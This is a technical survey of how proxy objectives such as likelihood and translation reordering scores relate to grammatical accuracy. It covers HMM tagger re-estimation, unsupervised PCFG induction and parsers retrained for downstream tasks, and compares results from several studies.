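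If annotators have tagged some text, a developer can set $h$ and $k$ by counting. Untagged text needs *re-estimation*, also called the forward-backward or Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts with rough values for $h$ and $k$ and uses them to work out how probable each tag is for each word. *Man* can also be a verb, as in "man the pumps", so in "I saw the man" the model might give it a probability of 0.98 as a noun and 0.02 as a verb. The algorithm adds 0.98 to the count of nouns and 0.02 to the count of verbs, does the same for every other word, and computes new values of $h$ and $k$ from the totals. It then repeats the process with the new values. The probability of the training text, which is the sum of $p(W,T)$ over all possible tag sequences, never decreases from one round to the next.

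Merialdo used about a million words of Associated Press news, hand-tagged with 76 tags, and kept 2,000 sentences for testing. Each experiment set the starting values by counting tags in some of the other 40,186 sentences. Re-estimation then ran for ten rounds on the words of all 40,186, without their tags. The percentages of test words with the correct tag were:

| Rounds | No tagged sentences | 100 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | All 40,186 |
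|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| 1 | 80.5 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| 5 | 84.8 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

Without any tagged sentences, accuracy rose in every round. It started at 77.0% because almost half the words had only one possible tag. When training started with 100 tagged sentences, accuracy rose for three rounds and then slipped. When it started with the full set, accuracy fell in every round, from 97.0% to 95.2%, and the number of errors grew by 60%, from 1,365 to 2,183.

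The reason is that re-estimation favors the tags that best predict the words, and these need not be grammatically correct. Suppose the words after some adjectives resemble those that usually follow nouns. Tagging those adjectives as nouns, wherever the dictionary allows it, could then make the text more probable.

Merialdo also tried limiting what re-estimation could change. One version kept the tag probabilities of the 1,000 most frequent words fixed. After ten rounds it made 1,784 errors, which avoided about half of the errors added by re-estimation but was still worse than not re-estimating. Another version, tested on a simpler model, kept the overall frequency of each tag fixed and made hardly any difference (2,141 errors against 2,196). The method of choosing tags did not cause the increase in errors, since picking the most probable tag for each word separately, instead of the most probable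 sequence, still gave 2,177 errors.

Merialdo advised tagging as much text by hand as possible, starting from counts, and testing each re-estimated model on tagged text kept out of training. Training should stop after a preset number of rounds, or sooner if a model does worse than the one before it. In the table, this rule would keep the 97.0% tagger unchanged and stop the 100-sentence tagger near its peak of 93.1%. The rule works only because it checks the tags themselves, and the same idea applies to early stopping in general.

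### When re-estimation helps

Elworthy (1994), in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, deliberately damaged good starting models to learn more about when accuracy falls. Some models lost information about which tags each word usually has, some lost information about tag sequences, and some lost both. Elworthy used a stricter measure of accuracy that counted only words with more than one possible tag. In one test corpus, only about a third of the words were ambiguous, so 95.96% accuracy on those words meant 98.69% overall.

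Accuracy can rise throughout training and still end below a trivial baseline. A model that started with only a list of possible tags reached at most 75.5% on that corpus in thirty rounds, while giving each word its most frequent tag, regardless of context, scored 89.2%.

In a second experiment, on Penn Treebank text, Elworthy found three patterns:

| Pattern | Accuracy during re-estimation | Usual conditions |
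|---|---|---|
| Initial maximum | Highest at the first round, then falls | Good starting model; text almost identical to the tagged text |
| Early maximum | Rises for two to four rounds, then falls | Good word information, but poor sequence information or different text |
| Classical | Generally rises | Poor word information |

All twelve tests with poor word information followed the classical pattern. The early rise in accuracy in the early-maximum pattern probably came from learning about words missing from the tagged text, which at first outweighed the damage elsewhere. The initial-maximum and early-maximum patterns are both cases of over-optimisation, because the text keeps getting more probable after accuracy has begun to fall.

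Elworthy suggested that re-estimation leads to models of similar quality in every case, so poor models improve and good ones get worse. Merialdo's results fit this only partly. The four runs in the table that began with at least 2,000 tagged sentences all ended between 94.4% and 95.2%. But the run without tagged sentences stayed below 90% even when Merialdo continued it for dozens of rounds. The quality of the final model therefore seems to depend on the starting model as well as on the objective.

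Elworthy could not use perplexity to decide when to stop re-estimation. Perplexity showed whether re-estimation was converging, but neither it nor the average probability of the tags correlated strongly with tagging accuracy. These were small models with explicit tags, so the result does not settle whether perplexity predicts the grammatical knowledge that researchers test with minimal pairs in neural language models.

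### One likelihood, many trees

Merialdo's dictionary ruled out most mistakes in advance. *Grammar induction*, the task of learning a grammar from unannotated text, has no such help. The usual model is a *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG), a set of rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. The probability of a tree $t$ is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a sentence $x$ is the sum over all the trees that could produce it:

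$$p(x) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}(x)} \; \prod_{r \in t} p(r)$$

A seven-word sentence has 132 possible binary trees, even before the nodes are labeled. Treebank training would count only the annotators' tree, but likelihood training counts all 132, so any tree that adds to the sentence's probability improves the training objective.

Park and Kim (2024), in *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction*, show that two grammars can give every sentence the same probability and still have different best trees. This can happen even with a tiny grammar in which every word belongs to a single category T and a phrase N has three possible forms: a phrase followed by a word (N T), a word followed by a phrase (T N), or two words (T T).

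| | Grammar A | Grammar B |
|---|---|---|
| N → N T | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| N → T N | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| N → T T | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best tree | Strictly left-branching | Strictly right-branching |
| F1 on "I saw the man with the telescope" | 0.18 | 0.73 |

Each tree starts from two words and adds the rest one at a time, on the left or on the right. Summed over both sides, each addition contributes a factor of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 in either grammar. Under both A and B, a sentence of $n$ words therefore has probability $0.6^{\,n-2} \times 0.4$, times the probabilities of the words themselves. The two grammars have the same likelihood on any text, yet one gets a far better F1 than the other.

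Park and Kim prove this for grammars with a single word category. With several categories, their order matters, so swapping the two rules usually changes a sentence's probability. For realistic grammars, their evidence is therefore experimental. They trained a large grammar 32 times from different random starts and found almost no correlation between likelihood and F1. On the field's usual scale of 0 to 100, F1 averaged 57.4 across the 32 runs, with a standard deviation of 6.0 and a maximum of 66.8. The original publication had reported 64.1 for the same method, so a score from a few runs may depend heavily on luck.

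Their remedy, *parse-focusing*, gives extra weight during training to phrases found in a few chosen trees for each sentence. By varying the chosen trees, they could train grammars with very different structures and compare the likelihoods. In this table a lower negative log-likelihood means more probable text:

| Trees given extra weight | F1 | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly left-branching | 8.9 | 116.5 |
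| Strictly right-branching | 39.7 | 116.1 |
| Random | 34.9 | 113.5 |
| From DIORA, a neural parser trained without a treebank | 50.0 | 111.6 |
| From another induced grammar, NBL-PCFG | 64.7 | 111.5 |
| From their own base model, FGG-TNPCFG | 65.3 | 113.4 |
| None (ordinary likelihood training) | 57.4 | 111.9 |

The random trees and the base model's trees led to almost equal likelihoods, but their F1 scores differ by 30 points. Left- and right-branching trees also have similar likelihoods and very different F1 scores, as in the tiny grammar above. Still, these two patterns have the worst likelihoods in the table, so likelihood does carry some information about structure.

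Guidance improved the trees without clearly lowering likelihood, which fits the explanation that the proxy does not determine the structure. The guidance need not come from a treebank, since combining trees from three parsers, all trained without annotation on the same text, raised average F1 to 69.6 and cut the standard deviation to 0.6.

### Why few rules are better for likelihood

Park and Kim also describe a *simplicity bias* in which likelihood training favours trees that reuse the same few rules. In a tree with six rule applications, all expanding the same symbol, the product of the rule probabilities can be 1 if every application uses the same rule, but it is at most $(1/2)^6$, or 1/64, if two rules are used three times each. Repeating one rule tends to produce strictly left- or right-branching trees, because the same kind of phrase then always sits on the same side.

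In the trees that Park and Kim examined, induced grammars used fewer distinct rules per sentence than the treebank did. Part of the gap in English may come from the treebank's conventions, because Park and Kim counted rules in the original trees, where a verb phrase can have three or more parts and so needs more kinds of rule. Comparing induced grammars with each other avoids this problem. In a grammar with five phrase symbols, the three most common rules accounted for 46.1% of all rule uses after ordinary training and 38.7% after parse-focusing.

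Likelihood could not distinguish between grammars A and B. With this bias, however, maximizing likelihood can select the worse grammar if the repetitive trees also make the text more probable.

### An objective based on paraphrases

An objective other than likelihood might determine the trees. In *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) assume that a phrase carries part of a sentence's meaning, so it should tend to stay together when someone rewords the sentence. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each sentence, then looked for the longest word strings that the original and a paraphrase shared.

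"With the telescope I saw the man" is a paraphrase of the usual example, "I saw the man with the telescope." The longest strings they share are *with the telescope* and *I saw the man*. The first is a constituent but the second is not, at least in the tree where the speaker uses the telescope, so the signal is useful and also noisy. *The telescope* gets no separate credit because it appears only inside a longer shared string. Counting every shorter string would also reward fragments such as *with the*.

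The *semantic information* of a tree $t$ is, up to a constant, the sum over its phrases $s$:

$$I(t) \propto \sum_{s \in t} F(s)\,\log\frac{|D|}{|D_s|}$$

$F(s)$ is how often $s$ is a longest shared string in the sentence's paraphrases, $|D|$ is the number of sentences in the corpus, and $|D_s|$ is the number of sentences for which $s$ is such a string. The logarithm reduces the weight of strings that are shared this way for many sentences. Chen and colleagues trained grammars with REINFORCE to raise this value. They kept the likelihood as a second term because it made training much more stable.

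Across five kinds of PCFG, the new objective raised average F1 by 13.09 points in English, 7.31 in French, 6.02 in Chinese and 4.92 in German. The improvement was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 combinations of grammar and language. The grammars needed no treebank, but their training used paraphrases from a language model trained on far more text than the grammars' own corpus. The comparison therefore changes both the objective and the information available in training. Prompting the same language model for trees directly gave an English F1 of only 36.16, so using it for paraphrases worked much better.

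Semantic information is still a proxy. Choosing the tree with the highest semantic information for each English sentence gave an F1 of 58.28, while grammars trained on the same signal averaged between 64.45 and 67.27. Chen and colleagues think the grammars smooth out noise in the paraphrases because the same rules have to apply to every sentence. If so, the direct choice is a case of regressional Goodhart. But in German, the direct choice was slightly better than any of the trained grammars.

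### Does a more probable corpus mean better trees?

Chen and colleagues also compared how well likelihood and semantic information predict F1. They trained eight copies of each grammar on likelihood, differing only in their random starts, and checked for every sentence whether the copies that gave it a higher likelihood also gave it a tree with a higher F1. The average correlations with F1 were between −0.01 and 0.11 for likelihood and between 0.63 and 0.93 for semantic information.

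Over the whole corpus, however, they found that likelihood correlated strongly with F1 early in training when they compared saved versions of the models from the same stage. For the basic neural PCFG, this correlation dropped below 0.4 late in training.

An older study, *Depth-bounding is effective* (Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2018), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It tested limits on how many times a grammar could place a phrase in the middle of another phrase, which people find hard to process. The system ran 20 times each with a limit of two, a limit of three and no limit. Across the 60 finished runs, likelihood and parsing accuracy were significantly and positively correlated (r = 0.39, p = 0.007).

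| Comparison | Correlation of likelihood with F1 |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: same sentence, eight trained copies | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Chen and colleagues: whole corpus, early in training | Strong |
| Chen and colleagues: whole corpus, late in training | Below 0.4 for the basic neural PCFG |
| Jin and colleagues: 60 finished runs, three depth limits | 0.39 |
| Park and Kim: 32 finished runs of one large grammar | Almost none |

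The reported correlations differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. A correlation of 0.39 means that likelihood accounts for about 15% of the variation in accuracy, and Jin and colleagues themselves call the correlation noisy and unreliable. It also falls in the range that Chen and colleagues found late in training.

The strength of a correlation depends on how different the compared models are. Early in training, some models have learned common word patterns and others have not, so a better likelihood often goes with better trees. Later, their likelihoods are nearly equal, and the small remaining differences have little to do with structure. Jin and colleagues' finished runs varied widely in accuracy, and a limit of two gave significantly better trees than no limit. Pooling the three settings may have strengthened the correlation, if the limit also affected likelihood. Their system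 also had only 15 phrase categories and used sentences of at most 20 words. Park and Kim, by contrast, compared repeated runs of a single setting with thousands of symbols, which leaves less variation in accuracy for likelihood to explain.

Likelihood is therefore a reasonable way to discard failed runs but a poor way to choose among good ones. Jin and colleagues used it in roughly this way when they combined, phrase by phrase, the trees from the ten most probable runs with a depth limit of two. The combined trees scored an F1 of 65.4, compared with 63.4 for the best single run, and leaving that run out of the combination lowered the result by only 0.1.

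### Is the grammar too small?

Competition for capacity was another possible reason for bad trees, but induced grammars leave some of their capacity unused. Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, found that many symbols meant to stand for different kinds of phrase end up with nearly the same rule probabilities. One pair of these symbols shared 71% of their most-used rules. As a result, a grammar with 30 symbols behaves like a smaller one.

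Park and Kim trace this collapse to the neural network that computes the rule probabilities. For example, the network scores a pair of child phrases partly by the size of the numbers that represent the pair, and every parent symbol uses the same numbers. If training increases them for one parent, the pair gains influence for all the others too, and the parents' rule probabilities become more similar. They held that size constant, enlarged the network, and replaced a component that often left its outputs stuck at zero.

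| Training method, 30 phrase symbols | Original network | Revised network |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 52.3 | 46.2 |
| Parse-focusing on trees from unsupervised parsers | 68.3 | 69.4 |
| Parse-focusing on treebank trees | 72.6 | 73.7 |

With treebank trees as guidance, the original network reached 72.6, so it could represent much better trees than it learned from likelihood training. Most of the gap was due to the training signal. The revised network scored higher than the original only when training also included guidance about structure. On likelihood alone it scored lower, but the drop could be chance because its four runs had a standard deviation of 5.2.

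Grammar size matters somewhat. In the 2024 experiments, increasing the number of symbols from 30 to 4,500 raised the average F1 of ordinary training from 51.2 to 57.4 but roughly doubled the spread between random starts. Parse-focusing with only 30 symbols reached 67.4. The 2025 system, with the revised network and 90 symbols, reached 70.2, slightly above the 69.6 of a parse-focused grammar with 4,500.

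Developers can also build more structure into the grammar itself. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, replaced the network that scores rules with a fixed formula that treats left and right children differently and accounts for similarity between symbols. This removed 99.94% of the rule-scoring parameters, made training more stable and gave the best results so far in six languages, though the best result in English also required the semantic information objective.

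### Compression and an invented grammar

All these grammars learned by assigning probabilities. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, tried compression instead. Their model represents each word as a list of numbers, merges neighbouring lists two at a time until one list represents the whole sentence, then reverses the merges to recover the words. A penalty limits how much information the lists can hold. Kemal and Lieck hoped that merging along grammatical phrases would be the most efficient way to compress a sentence. During training, the model scores every possible tree by how accurately its merges can be undone.

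Kemal and Lieck tested the model on an artificial grammar with 19 words and sentences of two to eight words. This let them list every valid tree for each sentence and count any of them as correct. They call the share of sentences that get a valid tree *parse-validity*. Random trees had a parse-validity of 0.15, left-branching trees 0.01 and right-branching trees 0.42, though right-branching trees dropped to 0.08 on eight-word sentences.

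Kemal and Lieck trained 96 copies on the same data with the same settings. Parse-validity ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 depending only on the random start, so the objective allowed a perfect grammar but did not reliably lead to one. They attribute the spread to training settling on different local solutions. This differs slightly from the ambiguity in PCFGs, where good and bad grammars can have equal likelihood, because a poor local solution may also have a poor training score.

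Parse-validity often peaked early and could then fall, so they ended training after 2,500 steps. At that point even good parsers could seldom reproduce their input. To see whether longer training would help, they took four copies that had learned the grammar well and continued to 15,000 steps, resetting the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, to its maximum:

| Random start | Validity, 2,500 steps | Sentences reproduced exactly | Validity, 15,000 steps | Sentences reproduced exactly |
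|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.897 | 0.092 | 0.862 | 0.649 |
| 74 | 0.994 | 0.172 | 0.966 | 0.644 |
| 93 | 1.000 | 0.057 | 0.328 | 0.851 |
| 134 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 1.000 | 0.713 |

Copy 93 lost most of its grammar but became the best of the four at reproducing sentences. With a smoother schedule, it kept a validity of 0.799 but reproduced fewer sentences (0.718). Kemal and Lieck conclude that finding structure and reproducing words compete for the model's capacity. The conflict is not inevitable, since Copy 134 improved greatly at reproduction without losing any grammar. Loosening the limit on information did not help.

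Copies whose trees often matched those of other copies tended to have valid trees, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Kemal and Lieck kept the 8 copies in every 24 that agreed most with the others, combined their trees phrase by phrase, and trained a new model on the result. Over seven repetitions, four with different random starts and three with fresh data as well, the new models averaged 0.93 on both validity and exact reproduction. Kemal and Lieck chose to keep 8 after seeing scores based on the correct trees, and they estimate that choosing without those scores would have lowered validity by about 0.05. The combined trees were never better than those of the best single copy, but a developer without correct trees wouldn't know which copy that was.

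### Scores against a single annotation

The artificial grammar also shows how much using only one reference tree can affect a score. The final models gave a valid tree for 93% of sentences, but matched the tree that had generated the sentence for only 49%. Their average F1 was 0.78 against that tree and 0.98 against the closest valid one. Kemal and Lieck could make this comparison because they had written the grammar, but nobody has a complete list of valid trees for English news.

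Annotation conventions also affect scores. DIORA's published F1 was 55.7 on reference trees converted to two-way branching. Park and Kim reran it, scored it on the original trees, and got an average of 43.6, a difference they attribute to the change in scoring. In the German treebank that Jin and colleagues used, a tree with two branches at every node has nearly twice as many phrases as the annotation, so a parser that produces such trees could score at most 67.5, even if it found every annotated phrase. Their own system scored 40.8, about 60% of that maximum.

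Jin and colleagues' parser also had no clear preference for how to divide *the old story*, giving *old story* a probability of 0.45 as a phrase and *the old* 0.55. The Penn Treebank doesn't divide such noun phrases at all, so leaving an uncertain phrase whole improves precision against the treebank. This improvement doesn't show that the parser has learned which division is right.

Some researchers acknowledge this limit. *A Computational Operationalisation of Competing Maturational Theories of Syntactic Development* (2026) scores induced grammars by F1 on 1,000 trees from a treebank of conversations with children and by likelihood on 91,901 sentences of child speech. It also compares them with a reference grammar of 1,387 rules, but does not claim that adult speakers have this grammar in their minds.

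Merialdo's error counts have the same limit. The 818 extra errors make the tagger worse for anyone who needs the annotators' tags, but you would have to read the errors to tell whether it had begun to confuse nouns with verbs or had shifted to another consistent way of labelling borderline words.

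## Parsers retrained on the needs of another task

When a parser trained on a treebank is retrained for the needs of another task, researchers can score its trees before and after to see whether it has lost grammatical accuracy. An early experiment of this kind came from machine translation in 2011, before neural networks took over the field. English puts a verb before its object ("wear sunscreen"), while Japanese, Korean and Turkish put the verb last. Google's system therefore parsed each English sentence, used hand-written rules to move its words into a verb-final order, and then translated it. A parsing error could leave the verb in the wrong place.

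### Choosing parses by word order

Katz-Brown, Petrov and colleagues (2011), in *Training a Parser for Machine Translation Reordering*, retrained parsers to improve this step. Their method, *targeted self-training*, works as follows:

1. Bilingual annotators translated English web sentences into Japanese as literally as possible and marked which words matched. A program used the matches to put the English words into the correct Japanese order. This gave 6,268 sentences for training and 7,327 for testing.
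2. A parser trained on *Wall Street Journal* trees produced a ranked list of 512 candidate trees for each training sentence.
3. The reordering rules turned each candidate into a word order, and a program scored that order against the correct one.
4. The tree with the best score joined the training data. If several trees tied, the one the parser had ranked highest won.
5. The parser trained again on the treebank and the chosen trees together.

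To calculate the score, cut the proposed order into as few chunks as possible, so that the words in each chunk also stand together, in the same sequence, in the correct order. With $|C|$ chunks and $|e|$ words, the score is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{|C|-1}{|e|-1}$$

In a five-word example from Katz-Brown and colleagues, the correct order is A B C D E and the parser's tree leads to A B E C D. The chunks are A B, E and C D, so the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. They also scored trees for a real sentence, "Wear sunscreen that has an SPF of 15 or greater." The correct tree gave the correct order and scored 1. In another tree, *wear sunscreen* was a noun phrase, so the rules did not move the verb behind its object. The resulting order split the ten words into three chunks and scored 1 − 2/9 = 0.78.

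Targeted self-training raised the average reordering score on the test sentences from 0.757 to 0.777. The labelled attachment score (LAS) on newswire fell from 85.31% to 84.48%. People then rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 ("nonsense") to 6 ("perfect"):

| Translation from English into | Original parser | Retrained parser | Confidence level of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 2.56 | 2.69 | 95% |
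| Korean | 2.61 | 2.70 | 90% |
| Turkish | 2.10 | 2.20 | 95% |

The improvement was small, since a rating of 2 meant only "some meaning/grammar". But it appeared in all three languages, although the training used only Japanese word order.

### Did the reordering signal make the trees worse?

The full results from Katz-Brown and colleagues only weakly support the usual reading of this experiment, that the parser gave up grammatical accuracy for better translations, though they encourage that reading by writing that attachment scores "typically regress". They tested two parsers, a fast *shift-reduce* parser that builds a tree from left to right and the slower Berkeley parser. They also tried ordinary self-training, which ignores word order and adds the parser's own top-ranked tree for each web sentence to the training data. In the table, "× 10" means the added trees counted ten times as much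 as treebank trees.

| Parser and added trees | Reordering score, web text | LAS, newswire |
|---|---|---|
| Shift-reduce, none | 0.757 | 85.31 |
| Shift-reduce, ordinary | 0.760 | 85.26 |
| Shift-reduce, ordinary × 10 | 0.756 | 84.14 |
| Shift-reduce, targeted | 0.770 | 85.19 |
| Shift-reduce, targeted × 10 | 0.777 | 84.48 |
| Berkeley, none | 0.780 | 88.66 |
| Berkeley, ordinary | 0.785 | 89.21 |
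| Berkeley, targeted | 0.790 | 89.32 |

At the tenfold weight, ordinary self-training lowered LAS by 1.17 points and targeted self-training lowered it by 0.83, so choosing trees by word order did less harm than not choosing them. The weight itself is a more likely cause of the drop, since LAS hardly changed at normal weight. Counted ten times, the 6,268 machine-parsed sentences outweigh the roughly 40,000 sentences in the treebank's usual training set.

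Retraining raised the Berkeley parser's LAS, slightly more with targeted trees than with ordinary ones. Even without retraining, this parser had a better reordering score than the best shift-reduce parser. Of the two parsers, the one with more accurate trees also produced better word order. Katz-Brown and colleagues give no significance tests for LAS, so differences of a tenth of a point may be due to chance.

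The choice of test text also matters, because the reordering signal came from web pages while LAS was measured on newswire. About 10% of the web sentences were commands, compared with 0.7% of the newspaper sentences used for training. A parser that learns to predict commands more often could improve on web text and make a few more mistakes on news, and LAS on newswire would reflect only the added mistakes.

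Katz-Brown and colleagues had no annotated trees for their web sentences, but they did have a treebank of questions, which newspaper-trained parsers handle badly. They repeated the experiment with 2,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing, so the signal and the LAS came from the same kind of text. The shift-reduce parser gave these results:

| Added to the newspaper treebank | Reordering score, questions | LAS, questions |
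|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.663 | 64.78 |
| Trees chosen by word order × 10 | 0.779 | 69.17 |
| Annotators' trees × 10 | 0.768 | 84.75 |

Here LAS rose with the reordering score. The average rating of the Japanese translations also rose, from 2.12 to 2.94, a much larger gain than on general web text.

A before-and-after comparison like this measures how much a parser changed on one kind of text, but it cannot by itself establish that the task signal caused the change, because retraining also adds new sentences and shifts the balance of the training data. The ordinary self-training rows are close to a matched control, since they use the same sentences at the same weight and differ only in how the trees were chosen. The question experiment has no such row, so some of its 4.39-point rise may have come from training on questions.

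### Distinctions that word order does not need

In the question experiment, the parser trained on annotators' trees scored more than 15 LAS points higher than the parser trained on trees chosen by word order, but its reordering score was slightly lower. Evidently, many of the errors that LAS counts did not affect the word order.

Katz-Brown and colleagues give the example of the labels *amod* and *advmod*, which mark adjectives and adverbs that modify another word. The reordering rules treat the two labels identically, so a parser that confuses them gets a lower LAS but the same reordering score. Likewise, the rules leave the three words of *red hot car* in place under any sensible analysis.

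The telescope sentence shows that two different meanings can also produce the same word order. The paper's rules put a verb's subject first, then its prepositional phrases, then its object, and finally the verb itself. If the speaker used the telescope, "I saw the man with the telescope" becomes *I / the telescope with / the man / saw*. If the man had it, the prepositional phrase belongs to the object. Judging by the sunscreen example, the rules move such a phrase in front of its noun, which gives *I / the telescope with the man / saw*. The word order is the same, so the reordering score cannot separate the two readings. The parser then keeps the tree it already preferred, and retraining reinforces that preference whether or not it is correct.

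Commands are different because their word order in Japanese depends heavily on how they are parsed. A subject stays at the front in Japanese, while a main verb moves to the end, so a parser that mistakes one for the other puts the word at the wrong end of the sentence. A case-sensitive version of the shift-reduce parser analysed 6.3% of the web sentences as commands before targeted self-training and 10.5% after. This agrees with the prediction that training on a task that ignores some distinctions should improve or preserve the structure the task uses, but not help with the rest.

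Retraining a parser to choose the best candidate also cannot correct an error that every candidate shares, as happened with the word *click*. It occurs once in the newspaper training text, as a noun, but web pages are full of instructions to click on things. In the test sentences, the Berkeley parser tagged it as a noun 35 times and as a verb 35 times before retraining, and as a noun 13 times and a verb 58 times afterwards. The shift-reduce parser tagged it as a noun 75 times and never as a verb, both before and after. It relied on a separate tagger that gave known words only the tags it had already seen them with, so none of the 512 candidates treated *click* as a verb.

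The same limit also helps keep the parses linguistically plausible, because every candidate comes from a parser trained on a treebank. A bizarre tree that happens to produce perfect word order will seldom be on the list. This reduces the risk of extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves outside the range where the proxy works.

Some risk of divergence remains, because correct trees don't get the highest possible score. Katz-Brown and colleagues ran the reordering rules on the annotators' trees for the test questions and got 0.788. The Berkeley parser, trained on annotated questions, scored 0.800 with an LAS of only 87.79%. The gap is small and may be chance, but training a parser to keep raising this score could eventually move it away from correct trees.

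### Training on trees and a task together

Targeted self-training chooses its trees once and then treats them as correct. *Training dependency parsers by jointly optimizing multiple objectives* (Hall, McDonald and colleagues, 2011) lets the choice of trees change as the parser improves. Its method, *augmented-loss training*, alternates between treebank examples and task examples.

Both kinds of example use the *perceptron* method, which gives each feature of a tree a weight and picks the tree with the highest total. If the parser gets a treebank sentence wrong, training raises the weights of the features in the annotators' tree and lowers those in the parser's tree. A task example has no annotated tree. Instead, the parser lists its eight best trees, and a program calculates the task cost of each, such as one minus the reordering score. If a tree further down the list has a lower cost than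 the top one, it takes the place of the annotators' tree in the update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \Phi(\text{lowest-cost tree}) - \Phi(\text{top-ranked tree})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Phi$ for a tree's features. Hall and colleagues prove that such training eventually stops making mistakes, provided that some set of weights ranks better trees above worse ones by a fixed margin. But a "mistake" means only that the list contains a better tree than the one ranked first. Suppose the list holds only two trees, with costs of 1 and 2, and a tree with a cost of 0 ranks third. Training then changes nothing and the parser never finds the best tree, which is the same as the *click* problem.

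The mixing schedule sets how many task updates the parser gets for each treebank update. Hall and colleagues tried three schedules with 10,930 reordering examples, on a transition-based parser, which works like the shift-reduce parser above, and a graph-based parser, which scores every possible link. The table gives reordering scores out of 100, with the percentage of sentences in exactly the right order in brackets:

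| Task updates per treebank update | Transition-based | Graph-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.49 (35.29) | 69.84 (25.71) |
| 0.5 | 78.19 (38.71) | 72.23 (28.99) |
| 1 | 78.39 (39.02) | 72.88 (29.99) |
| 2 | 78.67 (39.58) | 73.15 (30.03) |

Over 70% of the gain in reordering score came with the lightest schedule. Scores were still rising slowly with the heaviest schedule, so the experiment did not reach a peak. Hall and colleagues report no attachment scores for these parsers, so the paper doesn't show whether the trees became better or worse.

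They do give attachment scores for two other signals. In one experiment, a parser trained on newspaper trees was also trained on 2,000 questions with only the main verb marked. The transition-based parser's LAS on test questions rose from 67.97% to 76.27%, and its unlabelled attachment score (UAS) from 73.52% to 86.42%. It also became much better at finding subjects, though none were marked in the questions. In the other experiment, the extra signal rewarded long links more than short ones, and LAS on newswire rose slightly, from 88.64% to 88.84%.

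These gains show that training on a partial signal can improve the whole parse tree. But both signals came from treebank annotation, so optimizing for them could hardly conflict with grammar the way optimizing for a translation score might.

### Passing the task's error back to the parser

Neural networks allow a more direct method, in which backpropagating the task's error adjusts the parser. This is difficult because choosing a single tree is a discrete step, which gives ordinary training no useful gradient.

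The *straight-through* method ignores the obstacle. It calculates how the error would change if links could be slightly stronger or weaker, and adjusts the parser's scores as if they were the links themselves. Peng, Thomson and Smith (2018), in *Backpropagating through Structured Argmax using a SPIGOT*, pointed out that this disregards the rules of trees, such as the rule that a word has one head. Their method, SPIGOT, adds a correction. Let $\hat z$ list every possible link, with 1 for links in the chosen tree and 0 for the others, let $L$ be the task's error, and let $\eta$ be a step size. SPIGOT computes

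$$\hat p = \hat z - \eta \nabla_{\hat z} L, \qquad \tilde z = \text{proj}(\hat p), \qquad \text{signal to the parser} = \hat z - \tilde z$$

The projection, proj, finds the nearest list in which the values for each word's possible heads are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Peng and colleagues left out the other conditions on trees, such as the ban on loops, because checking them all was too slow.

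Suppose *telescope* can depend on *saw* or *man*, and the parser has chosen *saw*, so $\hat z$ = (1, 0). With a step size of 1, two possible slopes of the task's error lead to these signals:

| Slope for (*saw*, *man*) | After the step | After projection | Straight-through signal | SPIGOT signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.5) | (0.7, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, −0.5) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| (−0.5, 0.3) | (1.5, −0.3) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.3) | (0, 0) |

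A positive signal lowers a link's score and a negative one raises it. In the first row, the error would fall if *telescope* depended on *man*, and both methods move the parser toward that link. In the second row, the chosen link is already the better one. SPIGOT makes no change, but the straight-through method keeps raising the score of *saw*, which can disturb other decisions that use the same parameters.

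Peng and colleagues used the trees to help a second parser find *semantic dependencies*, links based on meaning. In "the man wanted to leave", *man* has a semantic link to both *wanted* and *leave*, though it has only one head in a syntactic tree. They trained the whole system from scratch on a random mixture of treebank sentences and semantic examples, so the syntactic parser kept learning from annotated trees. They trained the baseline's syntactic parser only on the treebank, then kept it fixed.

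| Training of the syntactic parser | UAS | Semantic F1, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank only | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| Treebank and task, straight-through | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| Treebank and task, SPIGOT | 92.5 | 91.6 |

SPIGOT lost less grammatical accuracy than the straight-through method and gained more on the task. Both methods were trained for the same task, so the task did not require most of the straight-through method's 1.1-point loss in UAS. With another set of semantic annotations, the two methods tied at 78.9 on the main test set.

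Peng and colleagues then divided the development sentences into those where SPIGOT training had changed the tree, about two fifths of them, and those where it had not:

| Sentences | UAS, treebank only | UAS, SPIGOT | Semantic F1, treebank only | Semantic F1, SPIGOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tree | 97.4 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| Different tree | 91.3 | 89.6 | 88.1 | 89.2 |

Where the trees changed, they agreed less with the treebank, and semantic F1 rose by 1.1 points. Semantic F1 also rose by 0.3 points where the trees stayed the same, so something other than the new trees must have helped there, and it probably contributed to the 1.1-point gain too. The sentences with changed trees were also harder to begin with, which left more room for improvement.

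Many of the changes followed the semantic links:

| Change to a word's head | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| The new head is also the word's semantic head | 17.6% |
| The new head depends on the word semantically | 10.9% |
| The old head depended on the word semantically | 12.8% |

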